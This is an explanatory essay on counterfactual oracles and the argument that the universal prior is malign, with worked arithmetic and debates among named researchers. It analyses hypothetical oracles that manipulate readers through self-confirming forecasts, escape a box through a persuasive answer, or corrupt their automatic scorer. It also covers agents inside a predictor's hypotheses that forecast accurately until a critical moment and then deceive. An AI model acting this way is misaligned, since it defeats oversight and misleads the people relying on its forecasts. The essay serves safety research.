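# Counterfactual Oracles and Manipulative Hypotheses in Their World Models

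## What is a counterfactual oracle, and why should it have no reason to manipulate?

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed type of artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions and is scored for accuracy only when nobody sees its answer. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke described the design in a 2017 paper, revised in 2018, as a way to get forecasts from an AI that might be far more capable than the people consulting it. They wanted to remove its motive to manipulate people. An AI scored on accuracy can raise its score by forecasting well or by publishing forecasts that push people into making them true. If only unread forecasts count, influencing people this way can't raise its score.

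The design has the oracle predict a world in which its answer goes unread. That world could contain an unsafe AI that has taken power, other oracles working on similar questions, or agents who simulate the oracle's situation and control what the simulated oracle observes. Any of these might arrange for the correct answer in that world to be one that serves their ends. People would then read a manipulative message, even though the oracle had nothing to gain by manipulating them. How well the design protects against this depends on what its safety argument establishes.

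### Boxes, and forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. A trader could ask one about share prices, a doctor about a diagnosis, or a politician about climate policy. The idea goes together with boxing, which means cutting a powerful AI off from the world except for one narrow output channel, such as text on a screen. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) see safety advantages in question-answering systems because they do not affect the world directly or engage in long-term planning.

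An oracle's answers make it useful, but they also let it influence the world. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong points out that the contents of those answers might get the AI out of its sandbox.

An oracle can influence the world through its predictions without any plan to escape. For example, if an oracle forecasts a high profit for a company, investors who trust it put in more money, which helps the company and moves its profit towards the forecast. A forecast that comes true because people have heard it is called a self-confirming prediction. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, so the system is rewarded for a correct prediction.

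*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate about such forecasts back to Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 doubted that a correct public prediction of social events was possible at all. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 with a fixed-point theorem. Suppose that announcing a probability p for some event makes the event's actual probability f(p). An honest public forecast is then a p for which f(p) = p, and at least one exists if f is continuous.

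Often there are several, and that is where an oracle becomes worrying. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast. The function in the example is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

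which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these figures is true once the newspaper has printed it. The AI has to print something, and one of its honest options all but closes the bank.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule is a way of rewarding forecasts under which a forecaster, whether a person or a machine, does best by reporting honestly. Let S(p, q) be the expected score from reporting p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every possible report p, and strictly proper if every report other than q has a lower expected score. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both widely used. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its negative is the loss that developers minimise when they train language models to predict text. The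 quadratic score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the report.

Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave a geometric description of all proper scoring rules, which Oesterheld and colleagues build on. Each rule corresponds to a convex function G, shaped like a bowl, over the space of possible forecasts. If the oracle reports p and the true distribution is q, its expected score is the height at q of the tangent to the bowl at p. The bowl never dips below its tangents, so the expected score is highest when the tangent touches the bowl at q, which happens when the oracle reports p = q. For a single quantity, such as a profit F, squared error also rewards honest reporting. If the oracle's answer is o and its reward is −(o − F)², its best answer is the expected value of F.

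The guarantee assumes that the forecaster's choice of p doesn't affect q. It fails when the report changes q, as in the bank example. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, and the honest forecast of 60% has 0.52. Forecasting a run with certainty has an expected score of 0.892, because a run then follows with probability 94.6% (own arithmetic). An AI that maximised its score and accounted for its own influence would therefore cause the run and misstate its probability.

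Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some dishonest forecast scores higher. They also prove that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities that followed it averaged 0.10. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast moves the world, they can design a rule that makes this error arbitrarily small. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even when the rule makes forecasts nearly honest, it scores some fixed points higher than others, so the AI still has a reason to steer toward those.

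The forum essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns more broadly that scoring an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that its attempts to do so could be very dangerous even if they never reach a fixed point. Better scoring rules alone will not fix this. The oracle's answer must also be unable to affect the world on the occasions when the oracle is scored.

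### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs, K, would lead to the oracle's escape once a person reads it. K might be a persuasive argument or a set of instructions with a hidden purpose. An escaped oracle could take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum, so an oracle with an ordinary reward would get more reward from K than from any honest forecast. Armstrong's announcement of the design, *Oracle paper*, compares the problem to cryptography. Alice wants an answer to her question, and the oracle must not be able to pass key information to an eavesdropper, Eve, along with the answer.

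The remedy is a random device that acts after the oracle has fixed its answer and before anybody has seen it. With a small probability ε, the device triggers the erasure event E. The system then hides the answer from everyone and sends it to an automatic scorer, which waits until the outcome is known and compares the two. In all other cases Alice reads the answer and the oracle's reward is zero, however good the answer turns out to be. If R is the ordinary reward for accuracy, the new reward is

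R′ = I_E · R,

where I_E equals 1 when the erasure event happens and 0 when it does not. The world in which erasure happened is the unread world, and the one in which people see the answer is the read world.

The reward now gives the oracle no reason to choose K. In the unread world, nobody releases the oracle, and the scorer treats K as a forecast, presumably a bad one. In the read world, Alice reads K and the oracle may get out, but the reward for that question is already zero.

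The positive half of the argument, that the oracle gives a useful answer, has three steps. Here o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, E( ) is an expected value, and E without brackets is the event.

The expected reward for an answer o is

E(R′ | o) = ε · E(R | E, o) + (1 − ε) · 0.

Because a random device sets ε, the answer cannot change it. So the answer with the highest expected reward in the unread world also has the highest expected reward overall, however small ε is.

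Next put in the squared error for R. The expected squared error of any estimate splits into the spread of the quantity and the distance of the estimate from its mean:

E(R | E, o) = −Var(F | E, o) − (o − E(F | E, o))².

Now suppose that a hidden answer has no effect on the outcome. Then E(F | E, o) = E(F | E): the expected profit in the unread world is the same whatever the oracle wrote. The variance does not depend on o either. The first term is a constant that the oracle cannot alter, the second is largest when it is zero, and it is zero at

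o = E(F | E).

The oracle's best answer is its honest expectation of what F will be if nobody reads the answer. If an erased answer could leak, both the mean and the spread of F would depend on the answer o, and an answer that calmed the market or frightened it into a predictable collapse could score better than the honest estimate.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues reach the same conclusion using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows for cause and effect and different kinds of node for an agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. They prove that an agent can have an incentive to influence a quantity only if a path of arrows still leads from that quantity to the reward after the links that give the agent no useful information are deleted. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so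 the agent has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. Their version of the counterfactual oracle flips a biased coin. Heads puts the system in "read mode", where the reward is always 0 and the arrows into the reward disappear, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. Tails puts it in "reward mode", where a machine gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Nobody reads the answer in this mode, so the arrow from the answer to the world disappears and the system has no ability to influence the world.

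In reward mode, though, the oracle still has an incentive to influence the world, because some states would give it a higher score than others. Only the missing arrow from its answer to the world prevents it from acting on that incentive.

### Leaving out the reward

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the scheme needs a reward at all, and Armstrong (2019) answers in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it does not. In this version the oracle is a sequence predictor, which receives a stream of observations and predicts the next one at each step. Sometimes a prediction is erased before anyone sees it, and the oracle then receives a special message e. The oracle therefore learns from a stream that contains observations, its own past predictions, and an e wherever a prediction was erased.

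To produce prediction number n, the oracle takes the history so far, h, adds an e to the end of it whether or not erasure is really going to happen, and asks which next observation is then most likely. The requirement that hidden answers have no effect becomes a condition on probabilities. For any two predictions p and p′,

P(y | h, e, p) = P(y | h, e, p′),

where y is the next observation. Given erasure, the prediction carries no weight in what comes next. The condition covers the whole distribution of outcomes, where the equation E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) covers only its mean.

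Armstrong considers counterfactual prediction easier to understand than ordinary sequence prediction once predictions are released into the world. An ordinary predictor has to find a prediction that holds given that it has made that prediction, and without a very good understanding of the world, nobody can tell in advance which one it will settle on. A counterfactual prediction avoids this circularity because it describes what would have been observed if nobody had seen it. Comparing the same system's forecasts with and without the message e also gives a measure of the prediction's influence. If the oracle gets no explicit message, it can make the counterfactual prediction by conditioning on the erasure in a causal model of the world.

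Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the oracle in machine learning terms. An erasure means the system has picked the current question as a training example. On all other questions, the oracle is in use and learns nothing. If the oracle cannot predict which questions will be picked, the training questions look just like those it answers in use, so good behaviour in training should carry over to use.

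In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further than Armstrong, whose oracle learns from the live world but only from the parts its answers have not affected. They propose training a predictor on a fixed body of data, with no way for the effects of its published answers to reach its training. They describe earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, and they hope instead to train a system that never develops preferences about outcomes.

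### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small artificial problem. They invented 26 companies and gave company number i a profit of 26 − i if nobody reads the oracle's forecast. If people do read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. This crudely models investors who follow the forecast. A neural network with one layer of 128 units served as the oracle.

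For the company whose profit is 6 when nobody reads the forecast, a well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. If people do read that forecast, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which is 30% more than predicted. If the oracle is instead scored on answers that people read, and it starts at 6 and corrects itself towards the profit it observes, its next forecast is 7.8, which raises the profit to 8.88. It then forecasts 8.88, which raises the profit to about 9.5, and so on. The forecast x settles where x = 4.2 + 0.6x, at 10.5 (own arithmetic). That forecast is exactly right, and it is 75% above what the company would have earned without it.

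The experiment tracked two errors during training. The gap between the oracle's forecast and the profit when nobody reads it shrinks towards zero. The gap between the forecast and the profit after publication does not. With these figures it cannot, because a perfect forecast of the unread profit misses the read profit by 30% of the unread profit (own arithmetic). The derivation predicts both results. Because the network and the world are so simple, the experiment mostly confirms that the reward works as the algebra predicts. It contains no answer like K, so it cannot show an oracle passing up a chance to escape.

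A second toy model of Armstrong's includes a rough stand-in for manipulation. The oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, the outcome depends on the prediction, and a tiny region around 2.5 represents a "hacked" answer that reduces the error to zero by illegitimate means. One oracle averaged past outcomes, with no model of its own influence. In 69.3% of a thousand runs it drifted to a self-confirming prediction of 4 with a large error, and in the rest it got stuck at −5. Another tried 101 possible answers in turn, found the hacked one, and kept giving it. The counterfactual oracle, which had a one-in-ten chance of erasure at each turn, settled at 1, the average outcome when no prediction is released. The hacked answer did not help it, because an erased answer never reaches the world.

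The averaging oracle did not aim to influence anyone, but feedback between its forecasts and the outcomes still made it fail. An oracle therefore needs a well-defined target as well as a lack of motive to influence people, and erasure supplies the target.

Heitzig thinks an answer of 6 has a simple problem when the company will earn 7.8. Anyone who reads the answer already knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. He would have the oracle report a range of values that stays correct however people act on it. A fixed rule would determine the range, leaving the oracle nothing to choose. For the company, assuming that investors react to some figure within the range, it would run from 6, the profit if nobody reads the answer, to the self-confirming profit of 10.5 (own arithmetic).

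The objection is strongest where the answer itself is the main cause of the outcome, as with an influential share forecast. For many questions, people react little to the answer and the two worlds hardly differ. For warnings, people want to hear about the world where the answer goes unread. Koen Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the forecast will prove wrong because people heeded it. An oracle that took account of its readers might answer that there will be no disaster, since the answer "disaster" would lead them to prevent it. Holtman also proposes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the model that the oracle plans with, so every real answer can go to its users.

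### What the argument assumes

The design stands on a few assumptions, and people pressed Armstrong on most of them as soon as he announced it.

The oracle's reward concerns a single question and nothing later. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers K to every question. Eventually an answer escapes erasure, Alice reads K, and the oracle gets free and collects the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. The episode ends before Alice reads the answer, and continues until the outcome is known only if the answer stays hidden, so nothing a free oracle does afterwards counts towards its reward. The commenter asked whether this amounts to assuming that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can make it episodic, and they can train the oracle episodically too.

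That settles what the designers reward, but the commenter's doubt is about what a trained system ends up pursuing. Everitt and colleagues explicitly adopt the working assumption that a system keeps behaving after training as if it were still optimising its training reward. This is true by definition for an idealised agent that maximises R′, but it needs evidence for any other system.

A hidden answer also has to stay hidden from everyone until the outcome is settled. This period is the prediction horizon, and the design works better when it is short. Keeping a prediction of next week's share price secret for a week is not hard. A prediction of the climate in a hundred years would have to stay secret for a century, and the oracle would wait just as long for its first feedback.

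If Alice repeats the question every time an answer is erased, she will soon have an answer, even if nothing leaks. The world in which one particular answer went unread is then no longer a world without the oracle's forecast. Asking a second oracle the same question has the same effect. One commenter suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong objected that this makes every answer depend on a very unlikely world. With an erasure chance of one in ten, three erasures in a row have a probability of one in a thousand (own arithmetic), and in that world Alice has asked three times, received nothing, and may be behaving oddly out of frustration. He preferred to make erasure rarer and forbid the repetition. But rarer erasure gives the oracle less to learn from, because it learns only from erased answers.

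The oracle must not be able to tell in advance which answers will be erased. Answers that are read always earn zero by design, so if the oracle could recognise a question whose answer would not be erased, the reward would not favour the accurate answer over K. The oracle has a reason to make even the read answers accurate because it has to choose each answer before the coin lands. This matters less in the sequence-predictor version, where the oracle assumes erasure every time.

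Finally, the automatic scorer has to be secure, because it is the one part of the world that a hidden answer still affects. If some string of symbols could make the scorer malfunction and record a perfect score, that string would score higher than the honest forecast in the only case where the oracle is rewarded.

None of these requirements looks impossible for a narrow numerical question with a short horizon, but meeting them may not make an oracle safe. The original paper proposes two designs, the counterfactual oracle and a low-bandwidth oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers people have judged safe in advance. It concludes that they are "both safe and useful". Wei Dai's post calls that conclusion wrong or misleading because the counterfactual design solves only some of the problems of predictors. A commenter in the thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* wonders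 whether the design's insight applies beyond specially engineered boxed oracles.

If all the assumptions hold, the derivation shows that the oracle will report E(F | E) and has nothing to gain from how its report affects the people who read it. But F can be any quantity, including a text that somebody in the unread world will write. The condition E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) requires only that the oracle's hidden answer not influence F, so other agents can still influence it. If another agent in the unread world chooses F based on how people in the read world will act on the forecast, then that agent's choice is the correct answer, and an honest oracle will report it.

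## How could a hypothesis inside a predictor have aims of its own?

A hypothesis can describe agents that have aims, even though it has none itself. An oracle cannot observe the world in which its prediction goes unread, so it has to rely on its data and its hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the data come about. Some of these hypotheses may be manipulative, meaning that they contain agents who choose the data in order to influence whoever uses the prediction. To work out what such a hypothesis predicts, the oracle has to work out what those agents would choose, and their choice then affects the forecast with as much weight as the oracle gives the hypothesis. An honest oracle can therefore report the choice of an agent that may not exist.

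Paul Christiano, whose question to Armstrong led to the oracle without a reward, argued in 2016 that hypotheses with aims of their own could dominate the beliefs of an idealised predictor. His blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, started a dispute that was still going in 2025. Most of the dispute is about how many bits it takes to describe one thing compared with another.

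### Prediction as a weighted vote

Suppose a gauge sends the oracle one reading a day, either 0 or 1, and the oracle has two hypotheses about it. The gauge shows 1 on nine days out of ten under hypothesis A, and on half of all days under hypothesis B. The oracle starts with a weight of 0.5 on each.

Following Bayes' rule, the oracle multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the reading that came, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the first three readings are all 1, the products are

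A: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645

B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

After rescaling, A has a weight of 85% and B has 15%. The forecast for the fourth day averages the two predictions with these weights, which gives 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about an 84% chance of a 1. The better a hypothesis has predicted in the past, the more it influences the forecast.

Under another hypothesis, C, the gauge behaves exactly as A describes for 1,000 days and then certainly shows 0 on day 1,001. A and C give each of the first 1,000 readings the same probability, so the oracle multiplies both weights by the same numbers, and the data can't change the ratio between them. If C started with a thousandth of A's weight, it still has a thousandth of A's weight before the reading on day 1,001. If C started with a thousand times A's weight, the oracle confidently forecasts a 0, even though the first 1,000 days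 of data fit A perfectly.

Ordinarily C would start with little weight, because it is A with an arbitrary exception. Christiano's argument depends on exceptions that add no length to a hypothesis's description.

### The universal prior

Statisticians call the starting weights the prior. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general one in the 1960s, and Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes his idea as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. Each hypothesis is a program for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A program that is L bits long has a weight in proportion to

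2^(−L),

so every extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of data is the total weight of all the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, the predictor compares the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents this as a formal version of Occam's razor: simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and Bayesian reasoning does the rest.

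*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a strong guarantee for a predictor that uses the universal prior. The predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a computable rule generates without randomness, and the limit is a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Nobody can run this predictor, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can identify them all. Theorists use it as an idealisation of what a very capable predictor might approach.

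Running time does not affect a program's weight in the universal prior, so a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run has the same weight as a fast program of the same length. The weight does depend on the programming language, because the language affects the program's length. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed constant, but a constant of 30 bits can change a hypothesis's weight a billionfold (own arithmetic).

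Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a restatement of Christiano's argument, illustrates why the choice of language matters with python^10, an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is to type one command that runs a passage of text as ordinary Python, and to write the rest of the program in that passage. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, these shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest description of the data from our world could work by describing a universe that has little to do with ours.

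### Agents who know that someone is predicting

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that closely resembles an oracle. People build it using the universal prior and feed it readings from a sensor. The next readings will come from a person who will think in a sealed room for a year and then write something down. If the predictor is good, people get the result of that year of thought immediately.

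Many programs could print what the person writes. Xu lists several for the similar case of someone typing. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from the beginning of time. The universe program may well be shorter than the one for the person and their surroundings, because the universe was simpler at the start than the Earth is now. But it also has to pick out one person's typing from everything else in the universe, which takes a long description. Xu's last program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. Christiano claims that a program like this could be the shortest of all.

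Xu starts by estimating how short a description of a universe with inhabitants could be. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short programs have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often. With the shortest program, the total is 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. A pattern of 10 cells is enough for growth that never stops, but Xu is only guessing that an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes to specify, is enough for intelligent life.

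Running a program for longer doesn't make the program itself any longer, so there is plenty of time for evolution to produce agents with preferences, and for those agents to spread and study their physics. In a 2021 story by Christiano, such a civilisation discovers that its entire physics may be a Turing machine with only 22 states. It has also simulated huge numbers of other civilisations, and knows that perhaps one in a million bases its theory of prediction on something like Turing machines. It infers that somebody may have a predictor that gives its universe a lot of weight. If so, the civilisation's behaviour affects that predictor's forecasts.

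To choose whom to influence, the agents then search the universes they care about for places where someone is using such a predictor to make an important decision. They also favour versions of the prior in which their own universe has a short description. No method predicts better than the universal prior across all possible sequences, so the agents can't predict well everywhere, but they only need to do so in the cases they choose. Xu suggests that they might ignore all but one in a million, or one in a billion, of the versions of the prior, and all but one in a thousand of the decisions. They can then give the remaining cases a billion to a trillion times more weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits (own arithmetic). People in this debate call that gain the anthropic update.

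The inhabitants of a simulated universe also need a way to influence the predictor's output. The program that describes their universe includes a rule for reading data out of it. They can't see that rule, but they can work out which rules would be short and put their data where a short rule would read it. Xu gives an example from our own universe. Some program prints a 1 for every hour after the year 2100 in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, so whoever controls the iron controls the program's output. That rule is too complicated to have much weight, so a civilisation would look for simpler ones. Christiano suggests a rule that reads data from the highest-energy events in its universe.

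Finally, the agents simulate the situation of the predictor they have chosen and send the same readings that its sensor receives. Their hypothesis therefore predicts every reading correctly and keeps its full weight. When the important prediction comes, they send something else. In the sealed-room example, they would send their own text instead of what the person was going to write.

Hypothesis C is longer than a program that simply predicts correctly, because somebody has to write in the exception for day 1,001. The agents' program contains only the laws of their universe, a starting pattern and a reading rule. The agents work out for themselves that they should be accurate until the right moment, so the switch adds no bits to the program.

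### What a camera costs

This matters only if the agents' program can compete with the program that describes what is really happening. Xu argues that it easily can, because the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, while a universe with agents takes at most a thousand bytes to describe. Xu admits that this argument is somewhat circular. The comparison is also not quite right, because the accurate program doesn't have to contain that megabyte either. It needs the laws of our universe, the starting conditions and an instruction to read the data at this particular camera.

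Wei Dai made the comparison more exact, in a reply that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. If the agents' universe has the same laws as ours, the lengths of the two hypotheses are roughly

real: K(laws) + K(our starting conditions) + K(address of our planet)

simulated: K(laws) + K(their starting conditions) + K(address of the simulation)

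The laws are in both lines, so they cancel. The simulators' technology isn't in the second line because the program produces it by running the laws forward. If the two sets of starting conditions are about equally complex, the remaining difference is in the addresses.

A program that only simulates our physics needs many bits to specify the location of a camera, because nothing in it distinguishes a camera that people use for decisions from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Christiano said in a discussion of his argument that such a camera is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to point to. The agents consider only places that matter, which saves them about 50 bits if one place in a quadrillion does (own arithmetic).

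Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe our universe and point to the camera, and 490 bits to describe the agents' universe and point to the data they chose to send. These totals are invented, but only the difference matters. A 10-bit difference gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the agents' hypothesis. Both hypotheses have predicted every reading so far, so the data haven't changed those odds. At the critical moment, the oracle gives the honest prediction a probability of just under 0.1%. If the agents' description were instead 10 bits longer than the honest one, the agents' prediction would get that 0.1%. A 20-bit change therefore takes the oracle from almost certain manipulation to almost certain honesty, and nobody can measure either total that precisely.

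The guarantee about mistakes doesn't rule out the bad case. Suppose the agents send a 1 and the truth is 0. The oracle gave the truth a probability of 1 in 1,025, so it loses about 10 bits on the logarithmic score (own arithmetic) and drops the agents' hypothesis for good. That is a very small total error over a lifetime of predictions, but all of it falls on the one prediction the agents cared about.

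Dai added that a civilisation could run a trillion simulations of us at once, and that simulations would then far outweigh the real world. The number of copies probably helps less than that, because picking out one copy from a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion of them (own arithmetic). A reply under Wyeth's post makes the same point, that a civilisation running a trillion simulations does not get a trillion times the weight of one running a single simulation.

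### Can the agents guess where to send?

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, replied to Christiano in 2021 that the agents have no way of finding the right channel. In the formal model, a Turing machine has work tapes, on which the simulated universe exists, and a separate output tape that the machine writes on but never reads. The output tape doesn't affect the universe, so its inhabitants can't observe it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 instructions that might affect the output, and each can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty (own arithmetic). However intelligent the agents are, their guesses can't match the true rule better on average than the prior does. Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would pick a guess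 at random and act as if it were right, which Christiano's story requires.

Christiano accepted the limit on guessing, but he didn't think it favoured the honest hypothesis. The honest program needs a reading rule too, and none of the 3^80 simple rules reads a camera. A recording made on Earth is a pattern of magnetisation on a hard drive that is moving through space, and a program needs a lot of extra code to find it. The possibility of swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of the honest hypothesis as well as the agents'. So the agents can use any rules that are shorter than the camera's and whose output they can control. They can try many at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, sending out photons of extreme energy or building a quadrillion cameras. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera for which Christiano couldn't find a simpler alternative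 that the agents could control.

He gave a similar answer about randomising. A civilisation that makes the attempt with 1% probability loses only 7 bits of weight, and its influence falls by much less than its weight. For example, if the agents' odds against the honest hypothesis are 1,000 to 1 and they halve their weight, their share of the vote falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

This answer seems right as far as it goes, because an objection that applies equally to both programs doesn't change the odds between them. It also resolves some other difficulties that Xu considers. For example, no agent can control a cell at the first moment of its universe, but the camera didn't exist at the first moment of ours either.

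Cohen then found a better rival than the camera, a program that searches possible universes for data that somebody is using for important decisions and prints those data directly. It would get the benefit of the anthropic update without involving agents who might later deviate. Cohen estimated the number of bits for each step in both programs, and gave a range for where he thought his estimate might end up after an hour's work.

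| What the program has to specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun when they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a controllable output correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send data that matter to important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| *All the steps with agents (own arithmetic)* | *96* | |
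| Direct search for important data, without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the program without agents is favoured by 66 bits, an enormous margin. Christiano disagreed with several of them. The fourth and fifth rows together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought that for any search for important data, there would be a simpler search for the kind of signal a civilisation would build on purpose. After this exchange, Cohen lowered his estimate for guessing the output from 40 bits to 25, and said his first impression was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

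They didn't settle it, and their ranges are too wide to do so. The lowest figures for the steps with agents add up to 47 bits, while the highest figure for the direct search is 100 (own arithmetic). Cohen warned that the ranges tend to move together, so these extremes are unlikely to occur together. But the figures are two informed people's guesses, and the dispute is over a few dozen bits.

### Can a predictor be too weak for such agents?

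In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, so the agents, who live inside a computable program, can't simulate anyone using it. At best they can simulate someone using a practical approximation. But practical predictors have to answer in a reasonable time, so their designers would favour fast programs, and a program that runs an entire universe before it gets to the data is extremely slow. According to nostalgebraist, the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and they have no weight in the practical predictors they can reason about. If so, agents like Christiano's can't take over a predictor that is too weak to run them.

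The agents also face a problem of self-reference. If the predictor counts their universe among its hypotheses, then their simulation of the predictor contains a simulation of the agents. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the agents have simulated the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment may already have passed for them.

One commenter replied that influencing a process doesn't require reproducing it. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess which signals officials use to decide whom to trust, and play to those signals, without simulating the government and the other nine experts. On this view, the agents only need a more efficient way to predict than the predictor's own. They couldn't find one if the predictor used its computing power perfectly, but the predictors people build don't. The commenter also doubted that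 all good predictors favour fast hypotheses, since physicists accept theories that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate exactly.

Nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that the idealised argument carries over. The agents would use an approximation of the predictor, which would contain agents using a still cruder approximation, and so on. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small at every level. In some fluid dynamics problems, a system behaves completely differently when a quantity is tiny than when it is zero, and this might be a problem of that type. The commenter answered that chess programs face a similar regress when they model an opponent who is modelling them, and that they play well even if they assume random moves at the deeper levels. The analogy makes it plausible that the regress is harmless but doesn't prove it.

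Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, had given a stronger reply in her review of Xu's post, arguing that a predictor doesn't have to run the agents if it can reason about them. In her story, wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it sees through its own eyes and not those of a wizard or a milkmaid. It studies which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want, and finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from exactly its point of view. It concludes that simulators are its real summoners and starts fulfilling their wishes.

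Kosoy thinks three conditions are enough for this to happen: the AI has a bias towards simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can reason well enough to study other possible universes in general terms. She believes any powerful AI needs the first, and that relying on the AI to lack the third is dangerous because that protection disappears as the AI improves. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), by David Matolcsi, also treats the universal prior as inessential and makes a more general argument. If Kosoy is right, nostalgebraist's objection holds for a weak oracle, but not for the very capable one that Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind.

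Another commenter on Xu's post doubted that a reasonable mind would ever be more than 95% confident in an argument like the summoned being's, since people don't stab their relatives because of abstract arguments about the universe. Kosoy answered that someone who became sure the simulators would reward the act might well do it, just as people let surgeons cut them open for their own good.

A 2025 discussion under Wyeth's post considered a predictor that someone could in principle run, which uses only programs up to a certain length that produce their predictions within a fixed time. One participant pointed out that this predictor still has a guarantee: its total mistakes exceed those of any K-bit program within those limits by no more than about K bits' worth. Another replied that a time limit would usually rule out an exact simulation of our universe, so the winning programs would be other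 efficient predictors, perhaps with goals of their own. A limit on total mistakes would not stop such a program from waiting for the right moment to make a false prediction. The second participant offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the guarantee would rule this out, but the thread contains no such explanation.

### How large is the effect?

Charlie Steiner's 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." appears in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. Whether a small effect is harmless depends partly on the question. If the oracle gives the probability of a yes or a no, a hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight can shift the answer by at most 0.1 percentage points. A mean can shift much more. If the oracle is forecasting a company's profit, and hypotheses with 99.9% of the weight predict 6 while a manipulative hypothesis with the other 0.1% predicts 6,000, the honest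 expected value is about 12 (own arithmetic). The problem goes away if the answer has to lie within a sensible range.

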